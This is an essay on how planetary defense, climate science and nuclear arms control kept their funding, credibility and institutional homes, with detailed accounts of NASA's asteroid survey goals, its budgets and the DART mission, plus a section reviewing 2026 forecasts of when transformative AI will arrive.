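# How Planetary Defense, Climate Science and Arms Control Sustained Long-Horizon Risk Work

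## What long-horizon risk work needs to survive

A long-horizon risk is a danger whose worst outcome may be decades or more away, so work on it must outlast budgets, governments and careers. Asteroid impacts, climate change and nuclear war are examples. A small community of scientists and officials kept working on each of them through decades when most of their funders thought the danger remote. Much of the money came a year at a time, so every year somebody with other uses for it could ask why work on something that had not happened should continue.

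In a 2017 interview with the journalist Andrew Revkin, the physicist Will Happer, known for arguing that more carbon dioxide is good for the world, said he wanted the long records of temperature and carbon dioxide to continue. He said government has trouble supporting them because members of Congress notice that the scientists were doing the same thing 20 or 50 years ago and ask, "Aren't you finished yet?" Revkin adds that the budget is shrinking for the Keeling curve, the record of carbon dioxide in the air at Mauna Loa, Hawaii, that Charles David Keeling began in 1958.

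Some long-horizon programs can show results more easily than others. Astronomers can estimate how many asteroids above a given size exist and report the share they have found. A carbon dioxide record is never complete; its value lies in its length, and nobody can go back and fill a gap. Arms control is harder still to defend by its results, because a year without nuclear war would look the same whether the work had succeeded or had been unnecessary.

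Three tests apply to every case: money, credibility and an institutional home. Money covers who pays, how far ahead the payer commits, and what the payer wants in return. Some payers were patrons, bodies that fund research mainly to serve their own purposes, which can change. Credibility means that people outside the field (legislators, journalists, scientists in other disciplines) accept its numbers, including those that make the danger look small or uncertain. An institutional home is the agency, office or university unit that employs the people, holds the budget line and answers for the work. A program can pass one test and fail another. The Keeling curve kept its scientific standing through years of uncertain funding. Congress abolished the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) even though it had a statute, a staff and a budget.

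### How Congress orders work and how it pays for it

Most of the programs in these histories depended on the US federal government, where ordering work and paying for it are separate acts. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno 2023), a Congressional Research Service guide for members of Congress, explains the distinction. An authorization is a law that sets out what an agency may or must do. It can also create the agency and suggest a sum, but it provides no money. An appropriation gives the agency authority to sign contracts and make payments from the Treasury for a stated purpose, usually within a stated period. Congress makes appropriations every year, while authorizations can be permanent or temporary. Temporary authorizations became more common after the Second World War, and by 1965 about a third of the budget depended on authorizing laws that Congress had to renew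 annually.

Since the 1920s, many laws have said that a certain amount is "authorized to be appropriated". Under House and Senate rules, that amount sets a maximum but no minimum. The House has held that even the words "not less than" don't require anyone to provide the money.

Appropriations also have more practical force than authorizations. If Congress appropriates money for something it never authorized, a member can object under the chamber's rules, but the chamber can often waive those rules, and once the appropriation becomes law the agency can generally spend the money. An agency with an authorization but no appropriation has instructions but no money to carry them out. The yearly spending law therefore matters more to a program that has to last than the founding statute does, although supporters can still cite the statute.

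Before Congress acts, the President sends it a budget request, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget assembles from agency requests. *A Brief Overview of the Congressional Budget Process* (Saturno, 2023) lists both the President's request and Congress's own budget resolution as parts of the process. Congress can provide more than the President requests, less, or nothing. The request still shapes the result because agency officials are expected to defend it in public, even if they asked for something different in private. A program left out of the request needs a member of Congress willing to restore it.

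Congress can order work and then appropriate far too little money to finish it. Suppose it orders an agency to inspect the country's 1,000 largest dams for their ability to withstand extreme floods, and to finish 90 percent of them within ten years. If each inspection costs $200,000, the $20 million a year that the law authorizes would pay for 100 inspections a year, and the agency could reach 900 dams in nine years. But Congress appropriates nothing for the first two years and $5 million a year for the next eight. That $40 million pays for 200 inspections, so after ten years the agency has inspected 20 percent of the dams.

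The agency may have a $300 million maintenance account, but it cannot draw on it freely. Saturno explains that an agency that receives no money for an authorized activity cannot use funds Congress provided for another purpose unless a law allows it. The agency's duty remains even without the money. It has missed a legal deadline that it never had the means to meet, and at $5 million a year it needs another 28 years to reach 900 dams. This can happen without any member of Congress voting against dam safety, and the asteroid survey that Congress ordered in 2005 had much the same problem.

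### Grants and budget lines

How scientists get funding matters as well as how much they receive. An agency such as the National Science Foundation awards competitive research grants by inviting proposals and having other researchers judge them. The winners get a fixed sum for a fixed term, often three to five years. A standing budget line is money that an agency sets aside for a named activity and requests again each year, usually starting from the previous year's figure.

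Grant programs are good at funding new ideas and dropping stale ones, which makes them a poor fit for monitoring. In the dam example, a university team with a three-year grant of $3 million could inspect 15 dams. To renew the grant, the team would propose inspecting 15 more by the same method, and it would compete with a proposal for a new theory of how dams fail. Reviewers told to reward originality will prefer the theory, as their criteria require.

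A budget line can be lost too, since it needs an appropriation every year and the head of an agency can often shrink it. But it tends to continue until somebody argues for cutting it, whereas a grant ends unless somebody argues for renewing it, and over 40 years that difference adds up. An established budget line also has an advantage when budgets run late and Congress passes continuing resolutions. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Federal Budget Process* explains that these provide interim funding for activities that no regular appropriation yet covers. They usually hold spending near the previous year's rate and block new programs, so an established line continues to receive money while a new program has to wait.

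### Three communities

Planetary defense means finding and tracking near-Earth objects (asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them near Earth's orbit), warning of impacts and preparing to prevent them. The subject gained scientific standing after 1980, when Luis and Walter Alvarez and two colleagues argued that an impact had caused the extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs. In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding most of the largest near-Earth asteroids. It opened its Planetary Defense Coordination Office (PDCO) in January 2016, and in September 2022 it flew a spacecraft into a small asteroid to change its orbit. Most of what the community has found is reassuring, which makes it harder to argue for funding.

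Climate science is by far the largest of the three communities. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how far extra carbon dioxide would warm the planet, but the continuous record of the gas at Mauna Loa began only in 1958. Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988 to assess the research. The science had become a basis for expensive policy and had organized opponents by 2009, when hackers released emails from a British climate research unit in what critics named Climategate.

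Work on nuclear risk began with veterans of the Manhattan Project, who founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945. In 1957 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, and started a series of conferences that became a model of Track II diplomacy, in which citizens of rival states discuss policy without formally representing their governments. The US government created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) in 1961 and closed it in 1999. Nuclear war could have come in any of those years, but reducing the risk is still long-horizon work because the weapons outlast the governments that manage them, and because each decade without a war made the work look less urgent to its funders.

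### The choice of cases

Nine cases come from these communities: four from planetary defense, three from climate science and two from nuclear arms control. Each left enough of a record to follow over time, and each had funding, credibility or an institutional home at stake. Selecting cases this way favors programs that survived, because they have websites, official histories and retired directors who give interviews, while a program that lost its funding in its third year may have left only one line in an old committee report.

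A study that looks only at surviving programs can credit their survival to something the failed programs also had. Suppose 100 programs started and 20 survived. If 18 of the survivors and 72 of the 80 failed programs had a supporter in Congress, the share is 90 percent in both groups, and the support made no visible difference. Someone who studied only the survivors could conclude that it was decisive, because they would not have the figure for the failed programs.

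ACDA is among the nine for this reason. It lasted 38 years before it was abolished, so it offers at least one check on explanations drawn from programs that are still running. Some of the survivors also came close to losing their money or their reputation, and those episodes are more informative than an untroubled success would be. But one abolished agency does not remove the bias. The cases can show how a particular arrangement kept money coming at a particular moment, but not how likely it would be to work again.

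### Transformative AI and the delay scenario

AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, may face the question that Happer heard from Congress. Part of the field's case for urgency is that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did, could be only years away. In a delay scenario, AI progress stalls or slows, and transformative AI is decades away. The likelihood of a delay depends on which forecast one believes. Forecasts made in 2026 differ by decades, partly because forecasters are predicting the dates of different events.

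The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a late estimate for artificial general intelligence (AGI), based on a large panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records at prediction) polled in April and May. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. The superforecasters' median year is 2047. The survey's demanding definition of AGI requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Because the 2050 median is conditional on the panel's agreement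 before 2100, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is lower than 50 percent. Multiplying 80 percent by 50 percent gives a rough estimate of 40 percent.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects far earlier dates and has moved them during the year. In April its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave medians of mid-2028 (Daniel Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Eli Lifland) for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. By 10 November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to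 automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

The November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and the AI Futures Project had explained in August that its forecasts describe progress as fast as is technically feasible. A treaty or a long regulatory pause could therefore bring about a delay scenario without proving the forecasters wrong about the technology. Even without such a slowdown, one of the forecasters, Brendan Halstead, gave about a 20 percent chance in August that an automated coder would arrive after January 2035.

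Other estimates fall in between. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects AGI, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, in two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, puts his median for transformative AI at 2038, with an 80 percent interval of 3 to 100 years. In February the evaluation group METR published a simple model in which AI does 99 percent of AI research and development by about 2032. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) also notes that changing a single parameter in the AI Futures Project's then-current model could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That forecast relied heavily on one uncertain number,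 though the project has since added other methods.

Recent measurements favor the earlier dates. METR spent 11 weeks examining research at the AI company Anthropic and estimated that scores for the company's models had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lifland and his co-authors call this assessment the biggest single reason for their new dates. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges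 from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

The record of past forecasts supports the same conclusion. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that most were too slow, the superforecasters' more so than the experts'. Todd, who sat on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94 percent by September. Since the panel's short-range forecasts were too slow, its AGI forecasts may be too, though a missed benchmark forecast is weak evidence of when AI will beat good professionals in every desk job.

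Delay is therefore likely enough to plan for, but it is not the default. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at not far below 50 percent, but still calls a plan with no fallback for a later date a bad plan.

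## The asteroid survey goals of 1998 and 2005

By the late 1980s scientists increasingly accepted that large asteroids occasionally strike the Earth, but nobody could say whether one would do so in the next century. In 1989 the asteroid 1989 FC passed close by, and the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, a professional society, urged the House science committee to act. The committee used NASA's 1990 authorization bill to direct the agency to hold two workshops, one on finding such asteroids much faster and one on deflecting or destroying them. The NASA astronomer David Morrison presented the first workshop's findings to the committee in 1993. When he returned almost ten years later, he recalled that the subject had had very little support outside the committee at the time of his first visit (Morrison 2002, *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids*).

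### The 1992 plan and the 1 km goal

*The Spaceguard Survey* (Morrison, 1992) reported that the first workshop's 24 members were most concerned about asteroids large enough to throw so much dust into the stratosphere that temperatures would fall around the world and harvests would fail. They put the threshold at an explosion of about a million megatons of TNT, which would take an asteroid between 1 and 2 km across. A smaller one could devastate a region without threatening civilization. The workshop set its target at 1 km, the cautious end of the range.

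NASA's workshop proposed six new telescopes with 2.5-meter mirrors, spread over both hemispheres. At $8 million each, plus $2 million for a coordinating center, the network would cost about $50 million to build. The members estimated running costs of $10 million to $15 million a year. They expected other countries to pay more than half, so that NASA's new spending would not exceed $8 million in any year before 2001. They calculated that within 25 years the network would find 91 percent of the large asteroids that could threaten the Earth, a job that would have taken centuries at the existing rate.

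NASA's workshop members wrote that until then people had been discussing a "relatively undefined threat" in terms of statistical risk. A survey could show whether any particular object was going to hit the Earth. The members put the chance that a large asteroid would endanger the Earth in the next century or two at less than 1 percent.

In July 1994 the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter, which made impacts much easier to imagine, and in 1995 a second study for NASA shortened the timetable from 25 years to 15. Still, nobody built the network as proposed. According to Landis, Johnson and Fast in *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, the NASA program that began in 1998 had no money for purpose-built telescopes, so astronomers adapted older ones that few people were using.

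In May 1998 Carl Pilcher, NASA's science director for solar system exploration, told a House subcommittee that the agency would find 90 percent of near-Earth objects larger than 1 km within ten years. Landis and his co-authors describe this goal as a directive from Congress, but Pilcher presented it as NASA's own commitment in his statement, which NASA later reprinted in its *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003).

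The cheaper telescopes required a different method. The 1992 plan was to search 6,000 square degrees of sky a month for very faint objects. Pilcher's figures called for 20,000 square degrees, about half the sky, but only for objects at least six times as bright. A small telescope misses a distant asteroid but may detect it when it comes closer, if astronomers are searching that part of the sky.

### Measuring completeness

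Measuring progress toward a 90 percent goal requires an estimate of how many asteroids exist, including those not yet found. One way to make this estimate is to check what share of the asteroids a survey detects are already in the catalog. The closer that share is to 100 percent, the more complete the catalog is. Suppose that in one year a survey detects 200 asteroids larger than 1 km, and 120 of them were in the catalog when the year began. The catalog was then about 60 percent complete. If it held 660 such asteroids, the whole population is about 1,100.

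This method works only if the unknown asteroids are as easy to detect as the known ones, and they usually aren't. The undiscovered ones tend to be dark, or to have orbits that keep them in parts of the sky where telescopes rarely see them. The survey therefore re-detects known asteroids too often, which makes the catalog look more complete than it is. NASA's 2003 team warned that such effects tend to make population estimates too low. It compared this method with two others: counting craters on the Moon, and simulating a survey to estimate what fraction of the asteroids it should have detected.

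A survey's reported completeness can rise because of better estimates of the total as well as more searching. The 1992 workshop estimated that about 2,000 near-Earth asteroids were larger than 1 km. By 2003 the estimate was about 1,100, so a catalog of 600 would have gone from 30 percent complete to 55 percent without any new discoveries. The estimate changed more for smaller objects. The 2003 team's formula gives about 95,000 near-Earth asteroids larger than 140 meters, while NASA later expected about 25,000. NASA had found just under 8,000, which is 8 percent of the first total and 32 percent of the second.

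### What a survey does to the risk

Finding an asteroid does not change its orbit, so the claim that a survey reduces risk needs explaining. If a class of 1,100 asteroids produces one Earth impact every 500,000 years on average, then before anyone has looked for them, the chance of an impact is 1 in 500,000 each year, or about 1 in 5,000 over a century.

A survey then finds 990 of the 1,100 asteroids, and astronomers calculate that none of these will hit the Earth in the next 100 years. Only the other 110 could still hit this century. If they are no more likely to do so than the 990 seemed before the survey, the chance of an impact falls to 1 in 5 million per year, or 1 in 50,000 over the century. The estimated risk is a tenth of what it was, although the survey didn't change any asteroid's orbit. If the survey had found an asteroid on a collision course, the estimated risk would have risen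 to near certainty, but governments would probably have had decades to respond.

The calculation assumes that orbits are predictable. Gravity dominates an asteroid's motion over a century, and the weak push from sunlight warming its surface matters mainly over much longer periods or after a close pass by a planet. Astronomers also need enough observations to fix the orbit, and must extend the forecast as the century passes. Comets arriving from the outer solar system for the first time don't fit this assumption, because nobody can catalog them in advance. The 1992 workshop thought that such comets and their relatives might make up a quarter of the most energetic impacts. The 2003 team put the hazard from all comets at about 1 percent of the hazard from asteroids, which made the assumption look much safer, although comets may account for a larger share of the very rare impacts by objects more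 than 5 km across.

### Why the second goal was 140 meters

By 2002 the surveys were doing well enough that NASA had to decide what to do about smaller objects. It gave the question to a team of 12 scientists under Grant Stokes of MIT Lincoln Laboratory. When the team's study came out in August 2003, astronomers had found about 60 percent of the large objects, according to Universe Today's *NASA Proposes to Search for Smaller Asteroids*.

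There is no obvious threshold below 1 km. Smaller asteroids do less damage but hit more often, so the team sorted them by size and multiplied the yearly chance of an impact by the number of people it would affect. Asteroids about 1.6 km across strike roughly once in 3.3 million years. If one killed a tenth of the world's 6 billion people, that would average 184 deaths a year. Asteroids about 80 meters across strike roughly once in 2,800 years, and with 22,500 deaths each time they average 8 a year. Adding up all the sizes gave the team's middle estimates of the number of people affected per year:

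| Kind of damage | Before any survey | Expected after the 1 km survey |
|---|---:|---:|
| Blast from impacts on land | 61 | 51 |
| Tsunamis from impacts at sea | 182 | 156 |
| Worldwide climate effects | 1,011 | 88 |
| Total | about 1,250 | about 300 |

The team then calculated that removing 90 percent of the risk from asteroids smaller than 1 km would require a catalog of 90 percent of the potentially hazardous objects larger than 140 meters. Potentially hazardous objects are those whose orbits come within 7.5 million km of the Earth's. The catalog would reduce the estimated toll from about 300 people a year to fewer than 30. Several combinations of telescopes, on the ground or in space, could complete it in 7 to 20 years for between $236 million and $397 million. The team thought the survey was limited by money rather than technology.

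To compare those costs with the benefits, the team valued a statistical life at $1.6 million, a US government figure scaled down to average world income. On its middle estimates, every system paid for itself in its first year. This was a strong argument for searching, but it gave little guidance on how much searching to do. Running LINEAR, the largest existing survey, for another ten years would have returned 181 times its cost, a better return over that period than any new telescope the team considered. The 140-meter threshold came from the decision to remove 90 percent of the remaining risk, which was a judgment, rather than from the cost-benefit analysis alone.

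The estimates behind the 140-meter goal were also shaky. Depending on the assumptions, the figure of 300 people a year could have been 81 or 1,105. More than half of the 300 were people in the path of a tsunami. The team expected most of them to escape, so it treated that part of the figure as a measure of property damage. The planetary scientist H. Jay Melosh had argued that waves from small impacts would break on the continental shelf and do far less harm on shore. If he was right, 140 meters is a less natural cutoff, because about half of the team's estimated risk on land comes from smaller objects. The team found, however, that the 140-meter result held across its range of assumptions. A new team revisited the question in NASA's *Update to Determine the Feasibility of Enhancing Search and Characterization of NEOs* (2017) and still considered objects of 140 meters and larger the right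 focus, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *New report assesses status of detecting near-Earth asteroids*.

Congress turned the recommendation into law in 2005, with changes. The team had asked for future goals to be set in terms of risk removed, but the George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act required NASA to find 90 percent of all near-Earth objects 140 meters across or larger by 2020. The team had counted only the potentially hazardous objects, about a fifth of the total. Legislators can check a count more easily than a risk estimate. But a count gives a 150-meter asteroid the same weight as a 900-meter one, and since surveys tend to find the big ones first, it probably understates how much of the risk has been removed.

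### Progress and the Rubin Observatory

NASA reached the 1 km goal at the end of 2010, about two years late. It missed the second goal by much more. In April 2025, five years after the deadline, the agency estimated that it had found about 45 percent of the objects 140 meters and larger, which is half the target, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025).

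Before 2020, NASA was finding about 500 objects of this size a year and said it did not expect to meet the deadline with mainly ground-based telescopes. If the population is 25,000, raising the share found from 45 to 90 percent at that rate would take more than 22 years, until about 2047. That estimate is optimistic for the older telescopes, because the undiscovered asteroids are on average harder to find.

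Two new instruments should speed this up: NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that NASA is building for the purpose, and the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which has an 8.4-meter mirror and photographs wide areas of sky for many kinds of astronomy. The 2003 team knew of Rubin as a proposal called LSST. Its designers planned to find moving objects by subtracting an old image of each star field from a new one. The team noted that early work suggested LSST would search much more efficiently than the ground-based telescopes in the team's own study, but left it out of the estimates because nobody had fully tested the methods.

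The NASA Office of Inspector General expects Rubin and NEO Surveyor to find and track significantly more objects than current telescopes can. But it says a new detection is of little use until other observations have fixed the orbit, and much of that work falls to older observatories. Officials at two of them told the auditors that overdue maintenance was already hurting their ability to detect and follow objects, and one observatory needed to replace two old cameras. The office recommended that NASA plan how these observatories will handle the extra work. If they can't keep up, Rubin could produce many more detections than usable catalog entries.

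### Whether the goals brought money

The asteroid goals offer some evidence that an official target can help a long program keep its funding, mostly because a target with a date exposes a shortfall. Before 1998, searches for near-Earth objects competed with other science on scientific merit and won $1 million to $1.5 million a year. Once NASA compared the searches with the goal of finding 90 percent in a decade, Pilcher could tell Congress that the 1997 discovery rate was barely 10 percent of what was needed. NASA committed more than $3 million in 1998. A 90 percent goal also makes the 900th asteroid count as much as the first, even though reviewers who reward originality would see little value in finding another one.

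The size of the increase is less impressive, since three million dollars was well under half of what the 1992 workshop had wanted NASA to spend that year. Some of the increase might also have come without any goal, because a comet had hit Jupiter in the meantime, and Landis and colleagues credit the impact with giving the program significant impetus.

The 2005 goal fits the theory less well. Congress adopted the 2003 team's size limit but did not commit to building the kind of system the team had priced. Astronomers went on searching mainly from the ground, and NASA did not confirm funding for the final design and construction of NEO Surveyor until November 2022, 17 years after the law and two years after the deadline. Like the dam inspectors in the discussion of appropriations, NASA had a duty but for most of that time lacked the means to carry it out.

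The goal outlived its deadline, though, which may be the best argument for having it. Rather than let it lapse in 2020, Congress used the NASA Authorization Act of 2022 to direct the agency to prioritize NEO Surveyor and report every year until it reaches 90 percent. Auditors could measure NASA's progress against the number in the statute, and anyone asking for a telescope could cite it. A promise to "monitor the asteroid threat" would have been of little use to either of them, because NASA could not have failed to meet it. On this record, a numerical goal is worth having, but a program that needs money within five years should not count on such a goal to secure it.

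### After a goal is met

The 1 km survey avoided ending in a budget cut largely because the second goal was in place before the first was complete. NASA chartered the 2003 team when the surveys were a little over halfway to the first goal, and Congress passed the new goal five years before astronomers reached the old one. Telescopes used to search for large asteroids had also been finding small ones by accident, so searching for smaller asteroids was an obvious next step.

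But the second survey would remove less risk than the first. The 2003 team estimated that the first would remove about three-quarters of the original risk, some 950 people a year out of 1,250. The second would remove about 270 more, and the cheapest system able to do this would cost $236 million. Estimates of the danger had also fallen. The 1992 workshop put the average interval between impacts of 1 km or more at over 100,000 years, and the 2003 team put it at about 500,000. NASA's scientists published these lower estimates of the danger while they were asking for more money, which is good for the field's credibility but makes its funding harder to justify.

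A third goal would have to cover still smaller objects. The 2003 team thought that, with enough time and money, a survey could catalog nearly all the hazardous objects down to about 50 meters, the size at which air blasts become dangerous. The 140-meter survey would find about half of those along the way. Below 50 meters, the team expected little direct damage and so saw little reason to catalog objects, but in 2013 an object only 18 meters across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than 1,000 people. For objects that small, it may be better to spend money on a few days' warning, long enough to move people away from windows, than on a complete catalog.

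Some of the work has no end date. Astronomers have to keep updating the orbits, and new comets will keep arriving, which is why participants in the 1992 workshop wanted the search for comets to continue after the census of large asteroids was essentially complete. Astronomers cannot report a percentage completed for this work, and they will have to find support for it in the way that scientists do for long environmental records.

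## How planetary defense won an office and a budget at NASA

When Congress ordered the 140-meter survey in 2005, it also added the detection of dangerous asteroids to NASA's statutory purposes. But within the agency, the work was only one small item in the planetary research account, and until 2010 it got less than $4 million a year. Dreier (2019) points out in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* that this was about 0.02 percent of NASA's spending and less than the travel budget for headquarters employees.

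According to budget figures from Casey Dreier, chief of space policy at the Planetary Society, a membership organization that campaigns for space exploration, planetary defense was getting more than 40 times as much by fiscal 2019. The table shows funding for selected fiscal years in millions of dollars. (Fiscal 2011, for example, began on October 1, 2010.) The last row covers only the NEO Surveyor space telescope and comes from *You just saved NASA's budget* (Kiraly, 2026).

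| Fiscal year | President's request | Amount provided | Share of NASA's budget |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2008 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 0.02% |
| 2011 | 20.8 | 7.8 | 0.04% |
| 2012 | 20.4 | 20.4 | 0.11% |
| 2014 | 40.5 | 40.5 | 0.23% |
| 2016 | 50 | 50 | 0.26% |
| 2018 | 50 | 76 | 0.37% |
| 2019 | 150 | 157 | 0.73% |
| 2026 (NEO Surveyor only) | 266.3 | 300 | 1.2% |

### What the money followed

The case for searching was much the same in 2019 as in 2005, because people already agreed that a large impact would be a disaster. Dreier looks for a political explanation instead. Public support doesn't seem to be enough to secure funding. The NASA Office of Inspector General cites a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which six in ten Americans called asteroid monitoring a top priority for NASA, yet the agency had missed its 2020 deadline because it lacked money.

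Alarming events led to laws. Congress ordered the first workshops after the asteroid 1989 FC flew past Earth, and it passed the 2005 survey act a year after astronomers discovered Apophis, a large asteroid that will come very close to Earth in 2029. But the 2005 act did not change NASA's asteroid budget. Dreier argues that the budget grew when asteroid work served a goal that NASA or members of Congress already had.

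In 2009 a committee set up by the Obama administration judged NASA's program to return astronauts to the Moon unsustainable. It proposed a "flexible path" that could include a visit to a near-Earth asteroid. A few months later the White House sent Congress a fiscal 2011 budget that canceled the Moon program and asked for more than five times as much money as before to observe near-Earth objects. NASA justified the increase partly by saying that asteroids might be destinations and resources for exploring the solar system. Later in 2010 the administration told NASA to send people to an asteroid by 2025, which it could not do until astronomers found one within reach.

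NASA changed the plan in its fiscal 2014 request. It proposed the Asteroid Redirect Mission, in which a robotic spacecraft would move a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon and astronauts would visit it there. This mission also needed a suitable asteroid. NASA asked Congress to double the money for observations, to about $40 million, and again cited its plans for astronauts.

The largest increase paid for the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), a mission to hit an asteroid with a spacecraft. Congress funded it in fiscal 2017 and 2018, before NASA had formally proposed the mission. Dreier thinks Congress probably did this because the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, which managed DART, was finishing one spacecraft and had no other planetary mission of its own to move on to. Between 2016 and 2019 the planetary defense budget grew by $107 million, of which about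 $92 million was for DART and only $15 million for observations.

### How well the explanation holds up

Dreier considers two other explanations. One is a report published in early 2010 by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. It described how larger budgets would improve the ability to detect and stop asteroids. NASA cited both the report and the plans for astronauts in its fiscal 2011 budget request, so either could explain the first increase. The report explains the fiscal 2014 increase less well, because it was three years old by then.

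The White House had already settled on the fiscal 2014 increase before the explosion over Chelyabinsk in February 2013. The explosion might still have made Congress more willing to approve the request, although NASA had also received everything it asked for in fiscal 2012.

The timing is better evidence for Dreier's view than the wording of the requests. An official who wanted a bigger survey for safety reasons would also have mentioned whatever the President cared about that year, so the wording shows how NASA presented the increase but not why the White House agreed to it. The timing evidence, which consists of two budget requests and one mission, supports the claim that usefulness to a bigger program helped, but it can't show that the money would never have come otherwise.

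White House support did not always bring the money quickly. NASA asked for $20.8 million for planetary defense in fiscal 2011 and ended up with $7.8 million, probably in part because the government ran on continuing resolutions that whole year. The full increase arrived a year later.

A program tied to somebody else's priority is at risk if that priority disappears. The Trump administration canceled the Asteroid Redirect Mission in 2017. Spending on observations fell from $44 million to $35 million the next year, then rose to $59 million in 2019. By then asteroid work had its own office and budget line, and no longer depended on human spaceflight for its justification.

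### An office and a budget line

In 2010, an advisory task force led by two former astronauts, Tom Jones and Rusty Schweickart, recommended that NASA create a Planetary Defense Coordination Office (PDCO), as the space news site SpacePolicyOnline noted in *NASA Establishes Planetary Defense Coordination Office*. NASA opened the office in January 2016, more than five years later.

In September 2014 the NASA Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, published an audit of the asteroid program. The audit found one program executive running a loosely organized collection of research projects, with no integrated plan, milestones or cost estimates. It recommended that NASA set up a formal program, and officials used that recommendation to justify creating the Planetary Defense Coordination Office (PDCO). Lindley Johnson, who had run the asteroid program for years, became the first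 Planetary Defense Officer.

The budget had reached $50 million by then, so most of the early growth came before the office existed. That order makes sense, because auditors are likely to ask who is responsible for $40 million a year, whereas an agency can let one official manage $4 million without attracting much notice.

In fiscal 2018 NASA moved planetary defense out of the research account and gave it its own budget line, listed at the same level as Mars exploration. The budget line mattered more than the office because it gave NASA a way to pay for spacecraft whose main purpose was to protect people. Before that, such a spacecraft usually had to win a scientific competition or find a sponsor in Congress.

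### DART and NEO Surveyor

DART was cheap and quick by the standards of planetary missions. The spending Dreier lists, including his projections from 2020 on, totals about $314 million. NASA launched the spacecraft in November 2021 toward Dimorphos, a small asteroid orbiting a larger one, Didymos. Neither threatened Earth. The pair made a good target because astronomers could time Dimorphos's orbit with ordinary telescopes, by watching the light dim whenever one asteroid passed in front of the other.

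Before the collision, Dimorphos took 11 hours and 55 minutes to orbit Didymos. NASA had decided in advance that a change of 73 seconds would count as success. The spacecraft hit in September 2022, and two weeks later NASA announced that the orbit had become about 32 minutes shorter. NASA had a clear public result within six years of the first substantial funding. It has not tested any other deflection method, such as using a spacecraft's gravity to pull an asteroid slowly off course.

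NEO Surveyor would do far more than DART to meet the 2005 goal. It will detect asteroids' heat, so it can find dark ones that reflect little sunlight. It can also search parts of the sky near the Sun where ground-based telescopes can detect very little. NASA requires it to find two-thirds of the potentially hazardous asteroids larger than 140 meters within five years, with a goal of 90 percent in 12 years.

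Under its earlier name, NEOCam, the mission competed for years in Discovery, a NASA program that picks the best planetary missions proposed by scientists. It reached the final round and received money for further study, but NASA never selected it. A catalog of orbits is useful, but it rarely answers the kind of scientific question that wins such a contest. After reviewing evidence from the National Academies, a NASA advisory group and others, the NASA Office of Inspector General concluded that planetary defense had been at a disadvantage because it was applied science.

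Once planetary defense had its own budget line, the telescope no longer had to win that contest. In September 2019 NASA announced plans to build the telescope as its second planetary defense mission, after DART. Officials predicted that it would let NASA reach the 90 percent goal 15 years sooner than ground-based telescopes would.

But a separate budget line did not guarantee enough money. NASA did not give the project what it asked for in fiscal 2021. NASA expected the project to need $174.2 million in fiscal 2023, but the project got $90 million. In May 2021, the mission's estimated lifetime cost was between $896 million and $991 million, with a launch in the first half of 2026. In November 2022, NASA set a firm baseline of $1.6 billion and a launch date of "no later than June 2028".

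The Inspector General's office blames funding constraints for the change. Managers concentrated on the telescope's instrument, the riskiest part, and put off work on the rest of the spacecraft. Delay raises costs because a project has to keep its engineers and contractors for longer. The managers also had to renegotiate contracts with two suppliers, which added $136 million. Some of the increase might have happened anyway, since the 2021 figure was a preliminary estimate and such estimates tend to rise. Still, NASA appears to have saved tens of millions of dollars a year but increased later costs by much more.

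### One full-time civil servant

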